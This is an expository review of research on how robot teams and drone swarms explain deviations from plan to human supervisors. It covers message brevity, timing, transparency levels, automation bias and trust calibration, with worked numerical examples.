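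For a team, the program would have to save the estimates each robot had when it decided, and use them in the comparison. Suppose blue fetches red because it estimates that red would take 300 seconds to arrive unaided, but the robots' logs later show that red would have arrived in 100 seconds.

| Estimates used for the comparison | Team complete if blue waits | Team complete if blue fetches red |
|---|---|---|
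| What blue believed when it turned | 300 s | 160 s |
| What the logs showed later | 100 s | 160 s |

Judged only by the later information, blue seems to have made a bad decision that delayed the team by 60 seconds. Its saved beliefs show that the decision was reasonable given its estimate of when red would arrive, but that estimate was wrong. An engineer should therefore look at how blue predicts red's movements, rather than how it chooses between waiting and fetching.

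The answer must also be about the particular run that the supervisor saw. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) finds that one method for explaining teams trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) describes the paths they are likely to take rather than what happened in a particular run. Such an answer might show that blue often fetches teammates, but not why it did so this time.

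Blue's beliefs cannot show whether its plan was the best one. Its planner compares only a few behaviours, so rerunning it would not reveal a better option outside that list. If the decision rule contained a bug, the rerun would repeat the bug and appear to confirm the choice. A proper test would need the robots' true positions and a wider search for alternatives. If the robots cannot communicate with one another, those positions may not be available until the mission is over.

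## Deciding how much to say and when

While blue drives toward red, other robots may also be leaving their routes, each with an accurate explanation. If they all report at once, the supervisor has to read several messages while watching the moving dots. A program that sends explanations during a mission therefore has to decide whether a deviation needs a message, what the message should include and what form it should take, such as text, an icon or an image.

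### Enough information and no more

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs, and no more. Singh, Baranwal and colleagues (2020), in *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams*, applied this principle to three humanoid robots moving objects around a table with nine numbered squares. Each move in the team's plan specifies a robot, an object, a starting square and a destination. The program covers the plan with as few groups of moves as possible, each containing at most four consecutive moves that share a robot or an object.

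Robots can describe several moves in one statement when the moves involve the same object. For example, robot A moves a toy duck from square 2 to 3, and B moves it on to 6. C then moves a cup from 4 to 1, and A moves the cup to 2 and then to 5. The robots can describe these five moves in two statements, one about the duck and one about the cup. After naming the duck once, a robot can use "it".

Singh and colleagues showed 25 people three videos of the robots carrying out the same seven moves. The robots described the moves in the program's groups in one video, one at a time in another, and in random groups in the third. After their first video, people wrote down what the robots had done. After all three, they ranked the videos.

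| How the robots described their moves | People tested on memory | Mean memory score (0 to 1) | Mean rank (1 = liked best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program's groups | 8 | 0.61 | 2.08 |
| One at a time | 9 | 0.58 | 2.40 |
| In random groups | 8 | 0.29 | 1.52 |

The differences in memory were not statistically significant, but the differences in preference were. People liked the random groups best, although they seemed to remember least from them. Two participants commented that the robots seemed to be really interacting only in the video with random groups. Asking supervisors which style of message they like may therefore be a poor way to choose one.

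The robots also named every robot, object and square in all three videos. The study therefore tested how to group information, but not whether leaving some of it out helps.

### Putting the most informative step first

Grouping moves takes no account of what the listener already expects. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, give the robot a second-order model of the plans and goals that the listener thinks it might have. The robot then scores each possible statement by how much it would raise the probability of the true plan in that model. When the robot is certain of its own plan π, the information gain of a statement o is:

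gain(o) = log₂ P(π | o) − log₂ P(π)

Suppose blue is going to fetch red, but the supervisor thinks it is equally likely to be fetching red, fetching green, exploring the east wing or going to recharge. "I am leaving this corridor" fits all four plans, so it adds no information. If red and the east wing both lie to the east, "I am heading east" fits two plans and raises the probability of the true one from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of one bit. "I am going to fetch red" fits only the true plan and gains two bits. A statement that contradicts the robot's plan scores minus infinity, so the method never selects it.

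Persiani and Hellström tested this on 10 people with a simulated warehouse robot. In each of 12 scenarios, the robot had to collect two objects and leave through one of three doors. People could see the robot, the objects and the doors, and the robot's planned actions were added on screen as text, one at a time. After each new action, they had to pick the robot's goal, meaning which objects it would collect and which door it would use, from three options or say they didn't know. They were not asked why the robot had that goal or whether its plan was a good one.

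When people saw the most informative actions first, they guessed the goal correctly 85 per cent of the time after seeing 20 per cent of the plan, or about two actions. They had to see half the plan to do as well in reverse order, and almost all of it in plan order. The early steps, such as going to the central corridor, fitted many goals, so seeing them first helped little. Reverse order started with the exit door, which ruled out some goals.

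In one example from the study, the steps ordered by how informative they were began with grabbing a red circle and then a blue cube, but the robot planned to grab the cube first. This order could mislead someone trying to predict the robot's next move. The printed algorithm avoids this by choosing the most informative steps and then putting them back in plan order.

The method also considers only planned actions as possible statements. Persiani and Hellström note that the goal carries the most information, so a robot that could state its goal might need only one sentence. Blue's program would need to consider beliefs as well, because "I found the task" is not a step in any plan. It would also need a quick way to search, because the algorithm tries every combination of a given size, and there are 142,506 ways to choose five steps from 30.

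### When a deviation needs a message

Surprise is one possible trigger for an explanation. In the kitchen survey by Wang and colleagues, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that someone wanted an explanation by 3.3. Their robot predicts surprise using a list of which actions people expect to follow each other action. If its next action isn't on the list for the current one, the robot explains it and then adds it.

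This would stop the robot from repeating itself, but it could also make it leave out a necessary explanation. Suppose blue explains itself the first time it stops exploring to fetch a teammate. The next time, "fetch" would be on the list, so blue would say nothing, even if it were fetching a different robot for a different reason. A supervisor's list would need to include the reason as well as the action.

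A supervisor's false belief can also trigger an explanation. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) argue in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* that a robot should detect, and even anticipate, false beliefs that would harm the task. By this standard, the robots need to correct a supervisor who is wrong about which corridor blue is using only if the mistake could affect a decision.

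TARS, a team coordinator from MIT, turns this idea into a numerical rule. MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration* reports that Zhang, Williams and three colleagues presented it at the 2024 International Conference on Robotics and Automation. TARS watches a team of people and machines and estimates what each member plans to do and believes about the others. According to Zhang's *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, it intervenes only when its estimate of the team's risk of failure exceeds a set threshold. It may then correct a belief, give an instruction or ask a question. For example, it might tell rescuers that a colleague has already gone to a certain room, or that nobody is covering an area.

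The mathematical framework is a chance-constrained partially observable Markov decision process, a way to plan when the system cannot observe everything that matters, here including what people believe, and must keep the probability of failure below a limit.

A control station could apply the same rule to its supervisor. Suppose it estimates a 40 per cent chance that the supervisor doesn't know why blue turned, and a 50 per cent chance that a supervisor who doesn't know would order blue back. The risk of a mistaken override is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. The station would send an explanation if the threshold were 10 per cent, but not if it were 30 per cent.

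The rule depends on the estimate of risk. TARS starts with a set of beliefs that its teammates might hold, and the researchers hope that machine learning will eventually let it generate new ones. Until then, TARS could stay silent about a dangerous misunderstanding that nobody had included in the set.

Low confidence can be a reason to speak or to stay silent, depending on what the system is uncertain about. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a program that recommends a compatible course of action when teammates' mental states conflict. One version makes no recommendation when its estimate of those mental states is too uncertain, to avoid spurious interventions. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a related coaching system that significantly improved the performance of pairs of people in two experiments while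 intervening very little.

A robot that is unsure of its decision has more reason to speak, because the supervisor may be able to check it. For example, a robot that is only 60 per cent sure it has found the right beam should say so. If it is sure about the beam but not about what the supervisor knows, a short message would be safer than silence, which could lead the supervisor to override the robot by mistake.

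### Sending explanations or waiting for questions

The supervisor can also ask for an explanation. This avoids unwanted messages, but they first have to notice the deviation and have time to ask. If blue sends its reason unprompted, the message can reach a supervisor who was looking elsewhere, but it may also interrupt something more urgent.

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, used a search and rescue simulated in Minecraft to compare always explaining, explaining on request and never explaining. According to Wang and colleagues, the result shows that well-timed explanations improve team performance. This supports paying attention to timing, but does not settle when a robot should wait to be asked.

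Even a very short unprompted message can change how people supervise. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), people watched three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its path. After six seconds it either stopped or corrected itself, unless the person redirected it first. In some runs, a list beside the map showed a warning icon for each robot that had strayed.

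In runs with six robots, the median number of robots that stopped was two without warnings and zero with them. People also redirected straying robots about two seconds sooner when they had warnings. But more than half of the 21 people in the analysis said that, with warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back rather than to monitor them.

About 81 per cent also said they tried to redirect robots by hand instead of waiting to see whether the robots would recover. This made sense in the game, where every departure was a fault and reduced the score. Blue's departure is deliberate, so a warning that reads only "off route" could prompt the supervisor to undo a good decision. Any alert the station sends about blue should include at least the reason for the departure.

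### When several drones explain themselves

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied what happens when several explanations arrive together. Their DroneResponse system lets a person supervise several search drones. The drones can fly lower and slower in bad weather, follow a person they detect, return to base when the battery runs low or the signal fails, and route around no-fly zones. The drones explain these actions without being asked, because the researchers thought missions were too time-sensitive to rely on the supervisor's questions.

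In the first design, a label on the map named the event, such as mist. A separate box gave the drone's action, the reason for it, and changes in the drone's speed and altitude. Twenty-six students from a course on drone software watched recordings of simulated missions and described what they thought was happening. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and followed it.

The researchers report that 83 per cent of the students could not understand or validate all the events that happened at the same time. (No whole number out of 26 gives 83 per cent, so some answers may be missing from the figure.) They then made four changes:

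- Information clustering put the description of the event and the relevant video frames in one box, so that people could check a decision without searching the screen.
- Uncertainty prioritisation showed this detailed box only when the drone's confidence was below a threshold. Otherwise, a coloured border around the drone's status panel showed that it was acting on its own.
- Event-action pairs put a short description of what the drone had detected and how it was responding next to the drone on the map.
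- Failure avoidance added a blinking controller icon and the words "Needs Human Control" when someone had to take over.

The main study used five videos of about 90 seconds each. Seventy-eight online workers without drone expertise watched one video each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. The researchers froze each video after a drone had explained its behaviour and asked viewers what was happening. The online workers also rated their workload.

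| What the video showed | Mission status that workers perceived correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|
| One drone follows an object it has mistaken for a person | 23% | 66.0 |
| One drone correctly reports mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| One drone wrongly reports mist while another correctly reports a person; minimal explanations | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| The same combination of events; detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
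| One drone re-plans its route while another asks for human control | 49% | 74.0 |

The most direct comparison of short and detailed messages is between the third and fourth videos. With minimal explanations, 64 per cent of the workers were aware of both events and understood the drones' responses, compared with 48 per cent with detailed explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the extra detail distracted people. However, if the workers were split evenly, only about 16 watched each video, so the gap might represent just a few people, and the researchers report no significance test. The shorter messages did not reduce workload.

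With the detailed explanations, only 25 per cent of workers recognised that the drone had switched from searching to tracking the person. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 48 per cent understood both drones' responses, unless the figures come from different questions.

People also had trouble checking what the drones reported. When one drone reported an event, over 80 per cent of the workers looked at its video or said they wanted to. When two drones did, in the third and fourth videos, only about 20 per cent said they viewed both feeds. One worker was busy comparing the drones' altitudes to make sure they would not collide.

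The request for human control worked better. Six of the seven experts noticed the mechanical failure and said they would have taken over. The message gave them a specific action to take, and they did not have to compare the map with a video.

On average, the workers could correctly report four details about the drones and their surroundings, however many events occurred. The researchers therefore recommend limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information. Blue's earlier message has four clauses, so it would just fit, but two robots sending messages of that length would exceed the limit. The study did not compare messages with different limits.

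#### Accepting false reports

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without question and overlook evidence against them. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang see evidence of it in the difference between workers' results on the first two videos. Workers perceived 23 per cent of the mission's status correctly when the drone was wrong about a person, but 62.5 per cent when it was right about the mist. Five of the seven experts also wrongly accepted that the first drone had found a person.

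The study shows that people can read a drone's explanation, look at its camera feed and still accept a false report. The researchers also conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their evidence does not support this because nobody watched the same events without an explanation. The first two videos also showed different kinds of event, and workers who saw the first often commented that objects in it were hard to recognise.

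### The confidently mistaken robot

Showing details only when a drone is unsure saves attention, but it has the serious weakness that a confidently mistaken drone gives the supervisor the least information. In the third video, the drone was highly confident about mist that was not there, so it gave only a minimal explanation. Only two of the seven experts caught the error.

The rule can miss many errors even if the confidence scores are accurate. Suppose a team makes 200 decisions, 180 with 95 per cent confidence and 20 with 60 per cent confidence, and these percentages match how often it is right. It will make about nine errors among the confident decisions and eight among the uncertain ones, so more than half of the errors will come with the shorter message. If the confident decisions were right only 85 per cent of the time, about 27 of them would be wrong.

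Blue would be especially prone to this unless its program saved the probabilities that its planner discards. Without them, a guess with a probability of 64 per cent would look like a certainty and never trigger the detailed message.

Longer text may not help. When the drone explained the false mist report in detail in the fourth video, workers perceived slightly less of the mission correctly than with the minimal version. People need a quick way to check the report.

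#### Evidence the supervisor can check

One remedy is to include evidence even when the robot is confident. A small image of the supposed mist would take little space and could show that the air was clear. Some workers who saw the fourth video said they had looked at the pictures in the explanation box instead of the live feed. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang expect that helping people evaluate a decision will work better than showing them a confidence score, but they have not tested this. They recommend giving this help when the drone seems unsure, which would leave out the errors it makes with high confidence.

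Images will not help if people cannot tell what they show, and some reasons cannot be photographed. Blue could send a picture of the beam, but not of its prediction that red will arrive last. To explain that prediction, blue could show red's predicted route and when blue last saw red. A supervisor who can see red's actual position could then notice that the prediction was wrong.

Another remedy is a short message that expands to show the evidence and the full reason when the supervisor selects it. This keeps the screen clear, but helps only if something makes the supervisor suspicious. In DroneResponse, the live feeds were already on screen, yet most people did not check both when two drones reported events.

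How much the program reports could also depend on the consequences of a mistake. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving priority to actions that could jeopardise the mission, and giving more detail about a possible victim than about a change in the weather. For example, suppose a false report of a person would waste 20 minutes and a false report of mist would waste one. A report of a person with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong would waste one minute on average. A report of mist with a 40 per cent chance of being wrong would waste only 0.4 minutes on average, so the report of a person deserves more detail even though it is more likely to be correct.

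This calculation still depends on the robot's own estimate of its chance of error. To reduce that dependence, the station could prompt the supervisor to check a random sample of confident decisions during quiet periods. If 10 per cent of the decisions reported with 95 per cent confidence were wrong, the operators would have reason to raise the threshold for short messages or stop relying on the scores.

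## What transparency does for supervisors' awareness, workload and trust

The drone study could not show how much a supervisor needs to see. Human factors researchers have tested this more often with software that recommends plans for uncrewed vehicles. They vary the software's transparency, which is how much a supervisor can see of what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

Supervisors may like an explanation, understand more because of it, work less hard, or intervene better. These benefits are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others. For example, a supervisor could enjoy blue's messages and find them clear, yet still mistakenly order blue back to its route.

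### Levels of transparency

Many of the experiments use the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It adapts Endsley's three levels of awareness to a person working with an automated agent. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and Level 3 adds its predictions and how uncertain they are. Some experimenters show the uncertainty separately, as a fourth step. For blue, the steps might look like this:

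| Step | What the supervisor would read |
|---|---|
| Action | I am fetching red |
| Reason | I found the task, and red would reach it last |
| Prediction | All three of us should be there in about 160 seconds |
| Uncertainty | I last saw red two minutes ago, so it may have changed course |

Each step of transparency normally keeps the information from earlier steps. A systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, narrowed 1,575 papers to 17 experiments, all of which added information cumulatively. If people do better at the third step, which adds predictions, the cause could be the predictions or just having more information.

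*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that Chen and colleagues suggested a supervisor who is short of time might need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome, but that nobody had tested this. Blue's message would then be "Fetching red. All three at the task in about 160 seconds." The supervisor would know how long to wait but, without the reason, couldn't check whether the turn makes sense.

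### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

The most important of the four claims is that transparency helps people intervene better. Researchers usually test it by making the system wrong some of the time. A supervisor who approves everything will accept all the bad advice along with the good, so the experiments have to measure both how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

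In Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on military missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, Plan A was the wrong choice because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions.

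The basic display showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in text and a graphic. The fullest display also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate good judgement from a habit of agreeing. If H is the share of correct recommendations that people accept and F is the share of wrong ones they accept, then:

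d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling good advice from bad, and a negative c means they lean towards agreeing. The table applies these formulas to the average rates in Bhaskara's review, so the last two columns are approximate. The rates for the basic display come from subtracting the improvements Bhaskara reports.

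| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | −0.29 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | −0.34 |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | −0.17 |

Showing reasons made people better at both accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Showing uncertainty as well did little to improve acceptance, but it raised the rate of correct rejection by 14 percentage points and weakened people's tendency to agree. If three in every eight recommendations were wrong, these rates would give about 68 right choices per 100 missions with the basic display, 80 with reasons, and 86 with both reasons and uncertainty. Response time and workload did not increase.

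This is good evidence that people can use reasons to judge a plan for several vehicles. It mainly concerns delivering an explanation, because the researchers designed the displays and ensured that the supporting information was always accurate. Participants also compared two plans before any vehicle moved, whereas blue's supervisor sees one robot already turning and has to work out the alternatives.

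#### When one more detail undoes the benefit

A study by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, is closer to the problem of a changed route. Participants guided a convoy of crewed and uncrewed vehicles through a simulated town while an agent recommended changes to its path. One version of the agent gave only the recommendation, another added a short reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third also gave the age of the report, such as one hour.

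People accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations when they saw the reason than when they saw only the recommendation. When the display also showed the age of the report, most of this benefit disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had made the advice ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog might still be right, and people could not check this on the display. Blue's warning that it last saw red two minutes ago could cause the same problem unless the supervisor can see where red is now.

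Stowers and colleagues used a task like Mercado's but showed predictions and uncertainty as separate steps. According to Bhaskara, people accepted correct advice most often with the fullest display but rated it the least usable. The researchers did not report full statistics for either result, so the differences could be due to chance.

#### More detail can also make people more agreeable

A follow-up by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, had a less encouraging result. In the first of two experiments, 73 students completed 150 missions. In each mission, a program recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the students then chose between them. The program was right 80 per cent of the time.

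The simpler display showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each measure and how it calculated the scores. If the program had not accounted for something, such as rain on a vehicle's route, the symbol for rain was missing from its graph, so a careful person could catch the mistake.

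With the fuller display, people accepted correct advice slightly more often (92 per cent of the time, against 88) but did not reject wrong advice more often. Their tendency to agree grew, with c moving from −0.30 to −0.48. Seeing how the program worked seems to have made its advice more persuasive without making people check it more closely.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, the fuller display again did not improve overall accuracy, although people decided faster with it. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that randomly mixing the two displays in the first experiment may have stopped people from learning to use the extra information, but the second experiment kept the displays in separate blocks. When the researchers pooled all their experiments with this task, the fuller display improved accuracy, reduced decision time and workload, and increased trust. The benefit is therefore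 probably real but easy to miss in a single experiment.

Participants in both experiments could also choose the fuller display. They did so for only 41 per cent of missions, and 33 of the 161 participants never did. Having the choice did not make them more accurate. In the first experiment, they asked for more detail on missions they thought were difficult, so they would be less likely to look closely at a mission that seemed easy but contained a mistake. An expandable message from blue would have the same weakness.

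#### Saying how sure the system is

A general statement of confidence may be less useful than a specific doubt. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment in which a vehicle-management program displayed its confidence in its advice as either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This did not make people more accurate, but a more transparent display did. In Mercado's experiment, the agent's messages identified specific uncertainties. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" gives a person something to check, unlike "somewhat confident". The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

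### Understanding what the system is doing

Better decisions suggest but don't prove that people understood more, so researchers also measure awareness directly with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They pause a simulation and ask people factual questions, such as where the robot is or what it will do next. With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness. In one experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART ratings. The reviewers suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

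Selkowitz and colleagues used SAGAT-style questions to test people who were monitoring a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Bhaskara reports that the first of four displays showed the robot's status, and the others successively added its reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Adding reasons did not significantly improve people's scores for understanding the robot's reasoning or for projecting what would happen next. Adding predictions to the reasons improved both scores, but adding uncertainty brought no further gain.

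This suggests keeping the clause about blue's expected saving. "I am fetching red because it would arrive last" may be easier to understand when the supervisor also knows what blue expects to gain. But the result comes from one experiment, in which Selkowitz's participants watched icons for one robot.

Nine of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed measured awareness, and the results were mixed. Some of the differences between them are useful for anyone writing explanations:

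- Licensed nuclear operators reported better awareness when spoken messages covered both what equipment had failed and why. Messages that covered only what had failed were less helpful.
- People watching a robot drive around a track were no more aware when it added the purpose of a turn ("in order to avoid a collision") to a message that already mentioned the obstacle.
- People monitoring uncrewed aircraft had better awareness when the display showed changes to the flight path, including where the aircraft had been and where it was going.

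People can easily guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle, but not why equipment has failed or that blue has found the task.

The aircraft experiments are the closest of these to supervising a departure from plan, because participants had to take over and steer around hazards. The review cites some evidence that transparency helped people start these manoeuvres sooner. This supports explaining route changes to a supervisor who can intervene, although the explanations in these experiments covered hazards and the aircraft's capabilities, not beliefs about teammates.

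#### A separate display can distract

Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear experiments also give designers of team displays reason to be cautious about describing automation on separate screens. When information about the automation appeared next to the component it controlled, operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload. In another experiment, where a single agent ran the whole plant, separate screens showing its past and current actions did not improve awareness or performance, and operators noticed fewer problems in the plant itself.

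A robot team's control station could repeat this mistake by putting every explanation in a separate window. A supervisor reading blue's reasons there might miss red driving into a blocked passage. Placing the message beside blue on the map should reduce this risk. However, the experiment changed both the type of automation and the display, so the location of the information may not have been the only cause of the result.

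Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts rather than professional supervisors, and some had as few as ten participants. Professionals may already know many of the reasons that helped these participants, or may notice errors that those participants missed.

### Working less hard

Most experiments have not found that greater transparency increases workload, even though more information takes longer to read. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, along with their effort, frustration and performance. The experiments by Mercado, Selkowitz and Wright that used this index found no significant differences in workload between levels of transparency.

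Sometimes a fuller display makes the task easier. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people took an average of 13.5 seconds to make correct decisions with high transparency and 18.0 seconds with medium transparency. They also rated their workload lower with high transparency, at 53.0 out of 100 against 57.6. A good display can reduce how much people have to work out themselves. For example, if blue states that red would arrive last, the supervisor doesn't have to estimate that from two routes and a map.

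Van de Merwe and colleagues found two exceptions. In one experiment, people looked at the displays for longer as the amount of information grew. In the other, they reported more workload, which the researchers attributed to the extra text. The evidence suggests that a well-designed display usually adds little or no workload, but it does not show that explanations reliably reduce workload. Most of the displays explained one system at a time, whereas several robots could send explanations at the same time.

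#### When the number of robots changes

A supervisor's workload also depends on what they were doing a moment ago. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7.

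In the first study, 16 people watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, with the number staying the same or changing by two between clips. People tended to rate their workload as equal or higher after the group shrank, and equal or lower after it grew, than when its size stayed the same. Hunt and colleagues suggest that the effort of watching the larger group lingers, while a gradual increase helps people adjust.

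In the second study, 18 people saw the number of drones change by between 4 and 16. Workload ratings showed the same pattern after changes of four, but it faded after larger ones. The researchers interpret this as a mental reset caused by the shock of a large change, and several participants did describe sudden increases as stressful. However, the paper's introduction predicts that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, and the differences instead became smaller, so the reset explanation needs a separate test. Accuracy fell after increases of eight drones and rose after decreases of eight.

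The first study suggests that a robot team's supervisor may not have attention to spare right after a robot leaves the mission, so the control station could wait a little before sending an explanation that isn't urgent. This suggestion is tentative because the effects were modest, the clips were very short, the drones explained nothing, and the participants had no robots to redirect.

### Liking and trusting the explanations

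A supervisor should trust a reliable robot more than an unreliable one, so an explanation that raises trust in both could lead to more mistakes. In the experiment that measured decision times of 13.5 and 18.0 seconds, trust depended on how reliable the advice was, averaging 3.14 for the more reliable system and 2.30 for the less reliable one. People decided faster with the more transparent display, but it did not change how much they trusted the system.

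Other experiments have found that transparency does raise trust, but their results differ on which information raises it. According to Bhaskara, Mercado's participants had to see both reasons and uncertainty before they trusted the agent's recommendations more than they did with the basic display. Selkowitz's participants trusted their robot more when they saw its predictions, but the increase was no longer significant when they also saw uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two studies based on the SAT model, also found that trust rose only up to a point.

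Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), who created the SAT model, view these results favourably. Their paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, concludes that the model helps people calibrate their trust, meaning that they rely on an agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. A trust questionnaire alone cannot support this conclusion, but Mercado's acceptance and rejection rates do.

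In Wright's convoy study, people accepted the fewest wrong recommendations when they saw a short reason. Yet they rated that version significantly less usable than the other two, and it had the lowest average trust score, although the overall differences in trust were small. A designer who picked the version that people trusted most or found easiest to use would not have chosen the one that best helped them avoid bad advice.

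#### Satisfied supervisors who did no better

*The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, a master's thesis by Kap (2022), found a similar gap between people's opinions and their performance. In the study, 46 people led a simulated search-and-rescue mission. They first worked with a robot that searched for survivors, then made a plan for a rescue robot to carry out. For half of them, the robots used the explanation style that people in an earlier survey had preferred for each situation, while for the other half, the robots used styles chosen at random.

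| Measure | Random styles | Adapted styles | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with explanations (out of 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | Yes |
| How understandable the robot seemed (out of 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | Yes |
| Situation awareness score | 82.1 | 83.9 | No |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | No |

People clearly preferred the adapted explanations and felt they understood the robots better. The study did not show that they were more aware of the situation or saved more survivors. With 23 people in each group, it could have missed a small benefit.

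The awareness test also did not ask about the robot's reasons, which explanations are most likely to help people understand. Kap paused the simulation once, after two and a half minutes, and asked questions such as where the robot was, what it was doing and what it would do next. These questions covered the first and third levels of awareness. The higher ratings for understanding might therefore reflect a real gain that the test could not detect, or just a feeling of understanding more.

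People in the adapted group also followed the robot's advice less often, an average of 4.7 times compared with 6.2, even though they trusted it more. (The medians printed in the thesis point the other way, but they are probably swapped, because the means and the statistical test agree.) A higher trust score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people rely on a robot more. Following less advice could be good or bad, depending on whether the advice was right.

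Kap's results are good evidence that people leading a simulated robot team like explanations suited to their role. Because both groups received explanations, the results are weak evidence about whether explaining helps at all.

### Showing the plan itself

A system could show people its whole plan and leave them to work out the reasons. Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHRIMP* with two robot arms doing tabletop kitchen tasks. A user typed a request, a language model turned it into a sequence of actions, and the user could watch those actions in a simulation before running them on the real robot.

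Thirty-five people each tried three versions. One hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one let them open, replay and edit each step. They rated the editable version as significantly more transparent than the one that hid the plan (4.77 against 4.34), and felt more in control. Showing only the main steps made no significant difference to either rating.

Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the plan and to work with it. That may be true, but the study can't establish that editing made the difference, because the full version did not score significantly higher than the version that only showed the steps. People also rated their workload higher with the full version, at 37.9 compared with 29.9 when they could only see the steps. This difference was significant only for the easiest of the three tasks, where several people found the extra controls unnecessary. Success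 at the tasks did not differ significantly between versions.

These users had time to replay and revise a plan for one machine. A supervisor would usually read a re-planning report during the mission, often with no chance to edit anything. The study therefore supports showing plans to people preparing a task, but offers little support for sending full plans to someone supervising a team during a mission.

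#### Short reasons against full reports

None of these experiments directly compared a short reason with a full re-planning report. In the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, each fuller display included what the simpler one showed, so people who saw more of the plan also saw any reasons the simpler display gave. Schroder's participants saw a plan or no plan, and none saw a reason instead of a plan. The drone study compared shorter and longer explanations, and the CE-MRS study compared two kinds of contrastive explanation.

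Wright's convoy study is the best indirect evidence for keeping explanations brief. A few words about fog reduced wrong acceptances, but adding one more detail undid most of the improvement. However, that detail was the age of a report, which is very different from a list of waypoints.

A direct test would show three groups of supervisors the same robot team making the same deviations. One group would get a one-line reason for each deviation, another would get a re-planning report, and the third would see only the map. The third group is needed because a short reason could work better than a full report and still be no better than no explanation. Some deviations would have to be real faults, so that the researchers could count both the good decisions that supervisors overrode and the faults they let through.

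## When the stated reason is wrong or misleading

In Mercado's experiment, the information behind the agent's reasons was always accurate. A robot team's information is not guaranteed to be accurate, and a wrong explanation can sound as plausible as a correct one.

### Honest reports of false beliefs

Suppose the green robot reaches the beam, finds no other robot there and tells the supervisor, "Blue is fetching red." Green's program worked correctly when it rewound blue's predicted track and inferred that blue had gone to fetch red. But blue had broken down in a stairwell before reaching the beam, and its radio had failed too. The supervisor now has a reason for blue's absence, so nobody goes to look for blue.

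Green's message depends on a single observation, a sighting of blue six minutes earlier. The rest is inference, and each step assumes the one before it. With invented probabilities, the chain might look like this:

| Green's belief | Chance it is true if the previous one is | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Blue has kept moving since the sighting | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Blue has found the beam | 0.8 | 0.72 |
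| Blue then chose to fetch red | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Red is now following blue's lead to the beam | 0.7 | 0.40 |

Each step looks safe on its own, but the whole account is probably wrong. A planner that keeps only the most probable answer, as Reasoner and Bezzo's does, would treat the account as fact.

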